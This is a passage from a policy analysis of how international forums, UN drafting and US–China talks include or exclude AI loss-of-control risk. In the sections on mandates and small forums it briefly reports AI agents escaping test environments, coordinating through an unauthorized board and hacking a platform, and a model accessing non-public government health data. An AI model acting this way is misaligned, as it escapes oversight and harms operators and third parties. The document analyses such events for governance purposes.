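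*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, draws the same distinction. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

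Whether catastrophic risk crowds out other concerns depends on how far the available attention and money can grow. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that covered dangerous capabilities in powerful models as well as discrimination, privacy and jobs. Executive orders have no fixed length, so including one subject did not require leaving out another. On the first day of the summit, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work mainly on AI's present harms. So alarm about catastrophe had not deprived other concerns of policy attention or money in the United States that week, even as it dominated the programme at Bletchley.

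Adding meetings would relieve the pressure on any one programme, but governments would need staff to attend them. The South Centre complains that AI governance is already spread over so many forums that governments with limited resources cannot follow it properly. A ministry with two officials working on AI may have to skip the session on financing to attend the one on loss of control. Crowding out is most plausible for governments with so few staff, and a survey of the American public cannot show whether it happens there.

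### Countries that build no frontier AI

Those who want loss of control on the agenda reply that the harm would spread beyond the country where a company trained the model. A system that copied itself to computers abroad, or disrupted payments and power supplies, could harm states that had no say in its development. States with few security specialists might well suffer most. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, by Abungu and Iradukunda, addresses those governments directly. Weak states also have little power over foreign developers, so an international forum may be their only means of influencing how those developers test their models.

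On this view, exclusion from the early summits is a reason for developing countries to claim a larger part in the safety discussion. The South Centre asked for a substantive role in setting "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks". On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, warned that unchecked AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity" and called for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety (Raja, 2026, *UN: Advanced AI could pose an "existential" threat, warns rights chief*). Türk's office exists to deal with the kinds of abuse that AI ethics scholars write about, and he evidently did not think he had to choose between those abuses and catastrophic risk.

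### Bargaining over safety and access

Governments can often strike a deal because their priorities differ. A state that cares most about loss of control could pay into a fund for computing and training, and a state that wants the fund could support outside tests of frontier models. Some groups already ask for both. According to CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process*, the Alliance, a civil society coalition, wants governments to agree on red lines for AI, discuss moratoria on systems with unacceptable risks, and tackle inequalities in who owns and profits from the technology. The G77 likewise called human oversight essential, provided that countries get help to put it into practice.

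A deal on "safety" could leave out loss of control. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* lists the network's five main projects, on multilingual tests, gender safety, public procurement, evaluation methods and health information. All of them could prevent harm, and the skills involved would help a country examine more dangerous models. But none specifically addresses systems that evade human control.

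Safety and access also conflict on some points, even when a forum has time to discuss both. The South Centre wants governments to promote open-source AI, which countries can adapt without depending on a foreign supplier. Someone worried about misuse will object that a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Export controls meant to keep powerful chips from a rival may also keep them from a country that wants to build a research centre. Negotiators would have to decide which models and buyers the restrictions should cover.

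### Self-interested warnings can be true

A company's warning about AI may be true even if the company has a commercial motive for giving it. Governments can check the warning with people who don't sell AI, such as academics and public testing bodies, although many of these depend on companies for access to models.

People can accept a company's warning about catastrophic AI risk without accepting its proposed remedy. If frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, that supports outside inspection at least as much as voluntary rules. The ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 reached much the same conclusion. Critics have a stronger case when they object to companies' influence over the rules than when they treat that influence as evidence that the danger is invented.

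### Where better evidence would help

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers can study how likely loss of control is, even if their estimates now differ widely. They can count the sessions a summit gave each subject and ask what the host dropped to make room. They can also compare companies' public warnings with their private lobbying, which would be the most direct test of the claim that firms use talk of catastrophe to avoid regulation.

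Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Two officials might agree that there is a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in the next twenty years. One puts it at the top of the agenda because so many people could die. The other puts clinics and electricity first because she thinks her government owes most to people who already lack them. A more accurate estimate might change either official's mind if it were much higher or lower, but they would still have to decide how to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss against a certain, smaller one.

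They may also disagree about who should weigh the risks. The groups that wrote to Sunak asked for an "equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to AI's harms, and they could have made that demand however likely a catastrophe was.

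## How the choice of forum includes or excludes an issue

Venue choice means choosing, or arguing over, the forum that handles an issue. The groups that wrote to Sunak before the Bletchley summit wanted seats at a meeting about frontier safety. They could also have taken their complaint to the International Labour Organization, a UN agency where trade unions vote alongside governments and employers, and where dismissal by algorithm is an ordinary subject.

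Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two American political scientists, developed the idea in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They used "policy venue" for an institution with the authority to make decisions about an issue, and their best-known case is civilian nuclear power. After the Second World War, the Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress controlled it almost completely, and both wanted the industry to grow. Opponents failed to influence either body. From the late 1960s they went to licensing hearings, the courts, other congressional committees and state governments, where people routinely asked about safety and cost. Their successes made the public more suspicious of nuclear power, which gave more institutions a reason to take an interest. By the end of the 1970s Congress had abolished the commission and joint committee, and utilities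 had stopped ordering reactors.

*Regime Shifting* (2004), by the American legal scholar Laurence Helfer, describes the international equivalent. In the 1980s the United States and European governments were unhappy with the UN agency responsible for patents and copyright, where developing countries were numerous and enforcement was weak. They moved the subject into trade talks, where they could offer market access in return, and got a strict agreement. Developing countries then raised patents in forums on health, farming, biodiversity and human rights, and used what they gained there to seek looser rules on medicines in the trade system.

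Helfer also noted a less ambitious use of the tactic, in which a government under pressure to act sends an issue to a forum where nothing of consequence is likely to happen. The government can then say that the issue is on a forum's agenda.

### How rules exclude a subject without an argument

Suppose the electrician in the apartment block gives up on the board and takes the wiring problem to three other bodies. Nobody in them has said that the wiring is safe, but their rules still make it hard to raise. The maintenance committee deals with shared areas, and most of the old wiring runs inside the flats. The owners' association discusses insurance, which would be a good way to raise a fire risk, but only owners may attend and most of the worried residents rent. The residents' forum admits everyone, but it takes up a subject only if all six floors agree, and the top floor doesn't want another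 bill.

An international forum's mandate sets out what it may deal with. Officials draft the agenda from the mandate, and governments send delegates who know the subject it covers and have instructions on it. If someone raises another subject, the chair can refer it to a more suitable forum without judging its importance. Even delegates who want to discuss it may have no instructions that would let them object.

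A forum's membership limits its agenda early, because excluded governments cannot propose items. Its decision rule usually matters last, although under consensus a single objection can stop the forum from adopting its agenda.

All of this is the general bias that Debnam distinguished from covert control. It becomes covert control when someone picks a forum because its rules will keep the subject out. The rules look the same either way, so an investigator needs evidence about why governments chose the forum.

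### Where an escaped civilian system belongs

The UN divides AI mainly into military and non-military matters. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts. The resolution limits both to the non-military domain but does not define that domain's limits.

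Delegates kept to this division the following month. On 24 September the Security Council debated AI and international security, and many speakers called for controls on military uses. The next day the Assembly held a meeting to launch the Dialogue. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported that delegates there discussed AI's social, economic and scientific effects but not its military uses.

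Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, have their own forum, a group of governmental experts in the Geneva weapons talks. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on AI in the military domain.

The UN Charter makes the Security Council responsible for international peace and security. The Council has no fixed list of subjects, but a government that wants an issue discussed there has to connect it with peace or security. The connection can be fairly loose. In 2000, for example, the Council discussed HIV/AIDS in Africa.

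An incident in July 2026 shows how these mandates apply to loss of control. AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Scientific Panel described the incident in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). It could do so because resolution 79/325 excludes military matters but does not limit the severity of the harms the Panel may consider. The weapons experts in Geneva would have had no reason to examine the incident because it involved no weapon.

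Now suppose that an army had been running the same agents to guard its own networks. The technical cause of the incident could have been the same as in the civilian case, but the Panel and the Dialogue could not have considered it. The Geneva group probably would not have either, because software that guards a network is not the kind of weapon it discusses. The Assembly's new mechanism on cyber issues might have considered what one state's software did to another's computers, but that would not cover why the agents disobeyed their operators.

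A civilian system that escapes control therefore falls under the mandates of the UN's Panel and Dialogue, which can assess and discuss it but cannot order anyone to act. The UN's mandates leave a gap for military systems other than weapons. This gap matters for civilian AI as well, because companies sell the same models to military and civilian customers, and an expert body limited to the non-military domain can examine only some of the uses of such a model.

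The limit could also come to cover more than it did in 2025 without any change to the resolution's wording. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI that set up a classified process for deciding which models it covers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) reports that the order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, and only a consultative role to the civilian standards institute. If more governments put their security agencies in charge of frontier models, they may be able to tell the UN's civilian bodies that the most important evidence lies outside those bodies' mandate.

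There was a reasonable case for limiting the panel to civilian AI. Weapons talks already existed, and states with large military AI programmes would have been more likely to oppose a panel that could investigate those programmes. But the limit leaves the Security Council as the only UN body that can both consider civilian and military AI together and impose obligations on every member state.

### The Security Council's meetings from 2023 to 2025

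The UK called the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, four months before the Bletchley summit. Speakers raised catastrophic risk there, including Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who warned that AI could lead to human extinction. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN body to govern AI.

The United States held the presidency for the second meeting, in December 2024. The transcript in Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024) shows how easily a subject can get on to the Council's agenda. Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, read out the provisional agenda, which placed AI under the maintenance of peace and security, and declared it adopted. Russia opposed treating AI as a separate subject in the Council, but it objected during the discussion, which continued anyway. China said a small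 number of countries should not write the rules for everyone. The United States pointed to the international network of AI safety institutes it had just launched.

The expert speakers influenced what the Council heard about risk as much as the agenda did. At two meetings formally on the same subject, members heard very different views of the danger. In 2024, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told them that there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk". In September 2025, under South Korea's presidency, Yoshua Bengio told them that scientists still did not know how to design AI systems that would always follow instructions, and he named loss of human control among the risks relevant to the Council.

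Governments were divided in 2025 over whether the Council was the right forum. France generally supported discussing AI there but wanted it to work with other processes, including the AI summits, according to the Stimson Center, an American think tank. Slovenia suggested regular briefings on how AI affects peace and security. Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework. Speakers raised loss of control, but they also covered disinformation, cyber attacks, peacekeeping, health, economic growth and internet access in Africa. The Stimson Center concluded that the Council would have to narrow its focus if it continued these discussions.

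Russia maintained its long-standing view that the Council would duplicate work under way elsewhere, naming the Geneva weapons group and the Assembly's cyber mechanism. This is a serious objection for autonomous weapons and cyber attacks by states, but it does not answer Bengio's point, because neither forum has a mandate to examine why a civilian model might stop following instructions. A delegation can refer part of a subject to another forum in good faith and still leave the rest with no forum to discuss it.

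Besides objecting to duplication, the United States opposed global governance of AI as a whole. *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, published by the United Nations, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who later led the American delegation in Delhi: "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control." He also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations he considered dangers to progress. The US therefore rejected both a type of forum and the case for worrying about catastrophe at all.

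This was an open refusal, an example of the first face of power. Kratsios spoke on the record at a meeting about AI, after Bengio had described the danger, and any government could have answered him. By the Delhi summit five months later, Kratsios had dropped the qualification about centralized control and rejected global governance outright.

None of the three meetings produced a resolution. Loss of control is also harder to connect to international peace than misuse is. When France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on frontier AI safety, in September 2026, it argued that AI was making dangerous cyber, biological and chemical knowledge easier to get. Someone who uses such knowledge to attack another country clearly threatens peace. The connection to peace is weaker when an AI agent escapes from a company's test without anybody intending harm, unless a government mistakes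 the agent's actions for an attack by another state.

### The smaller forums

Governments that find the UN too slow or too broad have several smaller forums. Only some of these could deal with loss of control.

| Forum | Members | Main subjects | Is loss of control within scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven countries, with the EU taking part | In 2026: children's safety, supply chains, incident sharing, infrastructure | Yes, through the Hiroshima process |
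| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine founding countries and the EU | How to test advanced models | Yes, as a technical question |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories by June 2026 | Supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026 | Cooperation on innovation and national AI capacity | Possible, but not a stated priority |
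| US–China arrangement | Two countries | Talks on risks and benefits; alerts about incidents | Probably, but there is no public definition of an incident |

Japan began the Hiroshima process when it chaired the G7 in 2023. Under its voluntary code of conduct, developers should check for several dangers, including models that copy themselves or train other models, which is close to what ministers described in Seoul in 2024. Companies report on how they apply the code, and an updated reporting framework came out alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in May 2026. In June, G7 leaders met in Évian, France, had a working lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and adopted nine declarations. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process.

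The omission could reflect other priorities. The leaders made detailed commitments on protecting children from AI systems, and companies can keep reporting under the framework even if summit declarations don't mention it. If a draft had included the process, this assessment would change. But the developers of frontier models were at the summit, and the leaders still did not use their declarations to support the G7's own code for those models.

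The network of AI safety institutes began work in November 2024. Its members compare methods for testing advanced models, and some, including the UK's institute, do their own research on loss of control. Specialists in a group like this can discuss whether a model deceives its testers without any minister having to sign a statement about catastrophe. But the network cannot stop a company from releasing the model, and China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so this forum also dropped the word "safety". The testing continued, so a forum's vocabulary alone can be a misleading guide to its work.

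Pax Silica, which the US launched in December 2025, is a non-binding partnership on the materials and equipment that AI depends on. At its summit in June 2026, the US and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. Chatham House, a British research institute, describes the partnership as a coalition built on supply-chain security and economic advantage rather than shared values. Loss of control would not naturally come up in an agreement about shipping chips and minerals, so there is no reason to think anyone suppressed it. Membership could still affect what governments say elsewhere. Tanner and colleagues report that many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models, after the US government delayed the release of one. Such governments have a reason not to ask awkward questions about the models' safety.

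China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to build their own AI capacity. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize, participants said it had no Western signatories and few African ones, and called it more about optics than clear commitments. They also said that Chinese AI law already uses risk categories from international safety reports, including malfunction. So China could put loss of control on the organization's agenda without changing its domestic position. But China's partners probably joined for the technology, and few of them have a reason to ask for the issue to be discussed.

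### The US–China arrangement on AI incidents

The forum with the fewest members may come closest to addressing catastrophic AI risk. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed in New York that each side alert the other to certain AI incidents, which ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes as ones that could threaten national security. Trump and Xi accepted the proposal when Xi visited Washington a few days later.

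The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) covers AI in three sentences, between items on drug enforcement and the lease of two pandas. The two countries set up a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, planned the next exchange for November and agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House used almost the same words but called AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for it.

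The choice of negotiators influenced what the US-China talks covered. Officials discussed AI during economic and trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and the US Treasury Secretary proposed the AI incident alert system. Officials still kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The two governments probably disagree most about chips, so excluding them may be why there was an agreement. A separate memorandum between the armed forces covered military crisis communications. The two states therefore separated civilian from military matters, as the UN does, and an incident involving an army's AI agents could belong to either channel.

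The published wording does not exclude loss of control. In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His statement is about as close as an American official has come to proposing loss of control as a subject for talks with China. China's summary of the agreement does not list either topic, though Xi called for human control of AI when he and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

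The main weakness is that neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither has said who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Without a definition, each government can also decide for itself what to disclose. If AI agents escaped from a laboratory and did little visible damage, officials could judge the event minor and say nothing without breaking the agreement.

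A workable definition of a reportable incident would not be hard to write. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests counting model theft, harmful autonomous cyber attacks, deception that gets round safety measures and significant loss of control, with a report due within about 72 hours. California already requires developers to report events involving loss of control. Secrecy is more likely to be the obstacle between Washington and Beijing, since a rival could learn something about what a model can do from a report that it had escaped.

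### What a small forum gains and loses

A smaller membership can change what states agree on, as in the earlier example of five states whose ideal texts on loss of control ranged from 2 to 9 out of 10. Under a consensus rule, all five could agree on nothing stronger than 4, because State A would object. If the other four meet without A, they can go as high as 8, the most that State B will accept. But if most frontier developers are in State A, the stronger text does not apply to the companies that matter most. A meeting between A and E alone would cover those companies, but the two states could again agree on nothing stronger than 4.

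According to the Scientific Panel's first report, as Tanner and colleagues summarize it, about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15 per cent is in China. The location of computers is only a rough guide to who develops frontier models. Still, a forum without the US would cover at most about a quarter of that computing power, and one with neither country about a tenth, while the US–China arrangement covers about nine-tenths with two members.

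The US–China channel leaves out nearly everyone who might be harmed. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is not part of the channel, so an alert sent through it would have reached Beijing but not Canberra, which would have had to rely on OpenAI or the US government to tell it separately.

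The GCSP article defends narrow agreements by arguing that states rarely start with a comprehensive system, and that civil aviation and nuclear safety grew out of limited practical measures. It recommends that governments concentrate on four extreme risks: cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that behave in ways their operators cannot predict or control. It concedes that the last is the most debated and the hardest to define. A small forum that limits itself to what its members already agree on is therefore likely to drop loss of control first.

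When there are many forums, an issue excluded from one can advance in another. Opponents of nuclear power and developing countries that wanted cheaper medicines both made progress because they could turn to another forum. Governments that wanted to ban landmines and nuclear weapons also took those issues out of forums where progress had stalled. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues report, one participant thought the UN could be useful as the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating other institutions' work without replacing it.

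Powerful states may benefit more than campaigners do from the choice of forum, however. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that such states prefer many narrow agreements because weaker states then struggle to bargain across subjects or build lasting coalitions. A powerful state can also leave a forum that becomes too demanding and set up another. Governments have turned to the UN, the OECD, the EU, the G20 and other bodies, but Chatham House judges that none has made substantial progress on global AI governance. A government can take part in all of these forums and still give a plausible reason in each for dealing with loss of control elsewhere.

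One way to distinguish avoidance from a sensible division of labour is to check whether a government that refers a subject to another forum then supports discussing it there. Russia would pass this test if it asked the Assembly's cyber mechanism to consider AI systems that act without anyone's instructions. The United States has partly passed it. On 23 September 2026 Kratsios again warned the Security Council against global governance of AI, and that same week Trump agreed with Xi to set up the incident channel. In 2025 the United States had objected to discussing the danger as well as to the forum. A year later it still objected to the forum, but it was willing to discuss serious AI incidents with China, whose developers came closest to matching its own.

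## How the UN's AI panel and dialogue were drafted and programmed

The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue are better documented than any of the AI summits. Between February and August 2025, negotiators produced seven successive texts on what the two bodies should do, the last of which became General Assembly resolution 79/325. None of the seven lists loss of control among the tasks of either body. The first text did give the Panel the job of issuing "early warnings", but the second, less than three weeks later, omitted this task.

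### The early warnings

Governments had promised the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, but left the details for later. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations as co-facilitators, the UN's term for diplomats who consult delegations, write each draft and decide which edits to include. The role gave them drafting control, the power to set the text that others must accept, amend or reject.

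The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February, set out the main ideas after two consultations with governments and one with outside organizations. It proposed that the Panel assess AI's opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks at least once a year. The Panel would also conduct "horizon scanning", a systematic search for developments that may matter later, and offer early warnings about fast-moving AI technologies.

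Governments need warnings sooner than they need assessments. Scientists can take a year to review the published research on AI models that deceive their testers. But if a new model starts doing this, governments need to know before companies deploy it widely, when the evidence may still be thin.

The zero draft, the first full version of the resolution, followed on 19 March. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) reproduced the draft's operative paragraphs to comment on them. Under these paragraphs, the Panel was to produce "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field". The paragraphs do not mention horizon scanning or early warnings.

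The published drafts and letters do not show who wanted the change. The UN's calendar of the negotiations, *AI Panel and Dialogue*, lists only one meeting between the two texts, a consultation with member states on 14 March. One or more governments may have objected there, or the co-facilitators may have made the cut themselves, either because they expected objections or because they thought "timely and adaptive" meant much the same. They had said in the elements paper that its contents were not necessarily proposals for the draft.

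The zero draft has 23 operative paragraphs, compared with 12 in the final resolution, and sets out two committees and how they would be appointed, so a wish for brevity is not a good explanation. The drafters may have had practical doubts, since experts with other jobs would struggle to monitor the industry continuously.

This case partly meets the tests for suppression. Somebody had proposed the function and it was in an earlier text, so a lack of interest does not explain its removal very well. But it is not clear who removed it, no motive was recorded, and the drafters replaced the wording with a similar phrase. The deletion also affected warnings of every kind, including any about jobs or disinformation.

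The early warnings had already been deleted when ICC commented on the zero draft, so ICC cannot have caused the deletion. It did want a narrower Panel, and asked for a clear statement that the Panel would do no new research and would only collect and explain others' findings. Under the next draft, summarized in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, the Panel is to synthesize and analyse existing research. ICC's influence is uncertain, because some governments may have wanted the same thing and the elements paper had already called for the Panel to draw on existing initiatives.

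| Text (2025) | Risk | Early warning | Panel's choice of subjects | Follow-up to the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Panel assesses opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks; no safety topic for the Dialogue | "Horizon scanning" and "early warnings" | Briefs when the Panel thinks them necessary; the Dialogue can suggest subjects | Non-binding outputs |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Same four subjects, plus "model biases"; still no safety topic | Neither term; "timely and adaptive outputs" | An expert committee defines research areas | Co-chairs' summary |
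| First revision, 15 May | Opportunities, risks and impacts, from existing research; Dialogue covers safety and human oversight | Timely and responsive assessments | Thematic briefs when the Panel thinks them necessary | Declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision, 4 June | As before, but "non-prescriptive"; safety heads a list of six topics | None | As before | Chapter in the review of the Compact |
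| Third revision, 24 June | As before, with a seventh topic | None | As before, plus working groups | Assembly resolution before the review |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | As before | None | As before | Negotiated declaration as input to the review |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | As before | None | As before | Consultations to agree "common understandings" |

In June, the second revision, published as the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), dropped the requirement that the Panel's assessments be timely, which was the last trace of the early warnings. Brevity is a credible explanation for this cut, since CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* noted that the draft had fewer details about both bodies. The co-facilitators had also cut a "Plenary on AI", a new arm of the Assembly that would have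 met twice a year, and an independent committee to appoint the Panel.

The Panel kept its freedom to choose subjects. Under the final resolution it publishes one annual report, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary", and no government has to approve the themes. The Panel plans to issue some briefs between reports, according to Tanner and colleagues, although the wording could be read as confining them to the annual report. In September 2026 it also described the escape of OpenAI's agents, about two months after the event. The Panel can therefore still warn governments about loss of control, but it lost the duty to do so, and nobody can hold it to account for staying silent between reports.

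### Safety enters the Dialogue's mandate

While the Panel's mandate narrowed, the Dialogue's expanded to include risk, so any attempt to keep risk out of the Dialogue altogether failed. The elements paper and the zero draft proposed that the Dialogue cover development, human rights, capacity-building and the compatibility of national rules, and neither mentioned safety. The first revision, in May, added "safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems" and "robust human oversight", and in June safety moved to the top of the list.

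The Assembly had already used the stock phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in a resolution of March 2024. The phrase can cover the risk of a chatbot giving bad medical advice or of a model copying itself to another company's computers. "Human oversight" is closer to loss of control, but it can also mean that an official must check a decision about someone's benefits.

The second revision also changed the purpose of the discussions. In the first revision, helping to achieve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals was one of the Dialogue's nine tasks. From the second revision on, governments were to discuss AI governance "with a view to" advancing those goals and closing digital divides, and safety became one of the topics under that purpose. A chair could use this wording to steer a discussion back to development, but a delegate who wanted to talk about dangerous models could point to the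 safety topic.

The G77 and China prompted the next changes when they said in mid-June that they could not support the draft, as Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported. They wanted more help for developing countries in writing their own AI policies and laws. One week later the co-facilitators issued the third revision. They expanded the topic of capacity gaps from two words to 41, including references to high-performance computing and access to AI applications, and added a paragraph telling UN agencies to help build capacity. They also added a topic on open-source software, data and models, but did not change the safety topic.

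Loss of control had no comparable sponsor. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organization, described disputes over capacity-building, human rights, the role of civil society and the exclusion of military AI, but named no government that wanted a passage on loss of control. None of the published drafts contains such a passage, so none was cut between them. The ministers' statement in Seoul a year earlier showed that some governments could accept one, but 27 countries had signed that statement and the resolution had to be acceptable to 193.

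The innocent explanation is that the negotiators avoided naming particular dangers because they wanted a text everyone could accept. The final resolution supports this reading, since it does not name loss of control, disinformation, job losses or discrimination by algorithms. The phrase "model biases", which the zero draft had listed among the things the Panel should identify, also disappeared, so scholars of AI ethics lost a specific reference to one of their main concerns. This looks like the general bias that Debnam described, in which negotiators seeking agreement favour broad words over specific ones, whatever the subject.

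However, the desire for a short text cannot fully explain the pattern, because the negotiators added detail when a large group insisted on it. The G77 and China could withhold consensus and together had enough votes to win in the Assembly. Nobody with similar influence seems to have insisted on including catastrophic risk.

### A day to object

On 4 June Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, told delegations that they planned to finish with a silence procedure. They described the draft as a mixture of governments' edits and "bridging proposals" on points where governments disagreed. Six weeks later, on Thursday 17 July, they sent every delegation a fourth revision and gave it until 1 p.m. New York time the next day to object.

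A delegation that objects must tell the people running the negotiation before the deadline. Diplomats call this breaking the silence. The text then goes back for more talks, or the sponsors take it to a vote without full agreement. If nobody objects, the sponsors can present the text to the Assembly as settled.

A delegation in New York normally needs instructions from its capital before it breaks the silence. The deadline fell at 7 p.m. on Friday in Madrid, 10.30 p.m. in Delhi and 1 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing. Foreign ministries in Asia therefore had one working day to read the draft, consult other ministries and decide whether to hold up a resolution that most of the world wanted. The third revision had already been public for three weeks, and CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* found only one main change of substance, so ministries had enough time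 to check the changes but not to find allies for a new subject.

The procedure also makes it harder to add missing text than to remove unwelcome text. A government that dislikes the words "human oversight" and one that wants a reference to loss of control have the same right to object. The first can ask for a deletion, which the others may accept for the sake of the rest of the text. The second has to propose wording that no other delegation has discussed and persuade governments that have already compromised on a dozen other points to reconsider the text. Anything still missing when a draft is placed under the silence procedure will probably stay out.

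The silence procedure did not produce the final text. The resolution that governments adopted, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), differs from the United Nations' fourth revision in two important paragraphs. At least one government probably broke the silence, but the published documents do not identify it.

One change in the final text restored two rules on Panel membership that had been in the third revision but were dropped from the fourth. The secretary-general must give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments, and no more than two members may share a nationality.

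The other change weakened the follow-up. The fourth revision called for governments to hold "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration" on AI governance before reviewing the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue hold "consultations" to agree on "common understandings". Negotiating a declaration would have forced governments to accept or reject specific sentences, including any that a delegation proposed on loss of control. Consultations can end with a general list, and a government that dislikes a subject has less need to oppose it openly.

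Some opponents of a negotiated text had reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. ICC favoured non-binding outcomes because participants could share experience without being "drawn into negotiations over wording". Global Partners Digital, which agreed with ICC on little else, wanted the Dialogue to avoid outcomes negotiated only by states. A government that shared either view could have asked for the change in good faith.

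The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August, according to its record. Rahimi-Midani (2025) described the preceding months of negotiation as difficult in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*. No state had a formal veto, but the co-facilitators had good reason to seek consensus, because a UN process on AI would have had little to offer other members if the leading AI powers had voted against it.

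### Seven topics in four sessions

Each Dialogue lasts at most two days, and its two co-chairs identify the main topics. The co-chairs of the first, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. In April, in the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, they proposed grouping the resolution's seven topics into four clusters. One cluster contained only the social and economic implications of AI, and the other three combined two topics each.

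No cluster had loss of control in its title. Safety shared a cluster with the compatibility of national rules, under the heading "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI: responsible and interoperable approaches". Human oversight was in a different cluster, with human rights. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the programme, which scheduled those two clusters for the same three hours on the second morning. Both topics bear on whether people can stop an AI system, but governments that sent a single AI specialist had to choose which discussion to attend. There is no sign that the co-chairs meant to split the subject, since they had also run the other two clusters in parallel the day before.

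The co-chairs later changed the second half of the safety cluster's title to "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", according to the United Nations website. This change and a similar one to the first cluster's title both matched the wording of the resolution, so the co-chairs may only have been tidying. But the second half of the safety cluster's title, which set out what speakers were to discuss, now covered only how different countries' rules fit together.

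Anyone could comment on the plans through a consultation form, which the OECD reproduced with its own answers. Respondents could choose at most four of the seven topics as priorities. They were then asked to explain their choice and to name any issues missing from the list, in up to 300 words each. The OECD answered that the topic on social, economic, technical and other implications would cover most potential issues.

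Other respondents used the open question to add subjects. In its published answers, CCG Delhi, an Indian research centre, proposed environmental sustainability, data governance and AI infrastructure suited to local conditions. It also asked the Dialogue to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" and prioritise cyber security, human rights and democracy. Respondents could have written about loss of control in the same boxes, but a count of the chosen topics could not show that concern, because people worried about escaping AI agents or about deepfakes would all have ticked safety.

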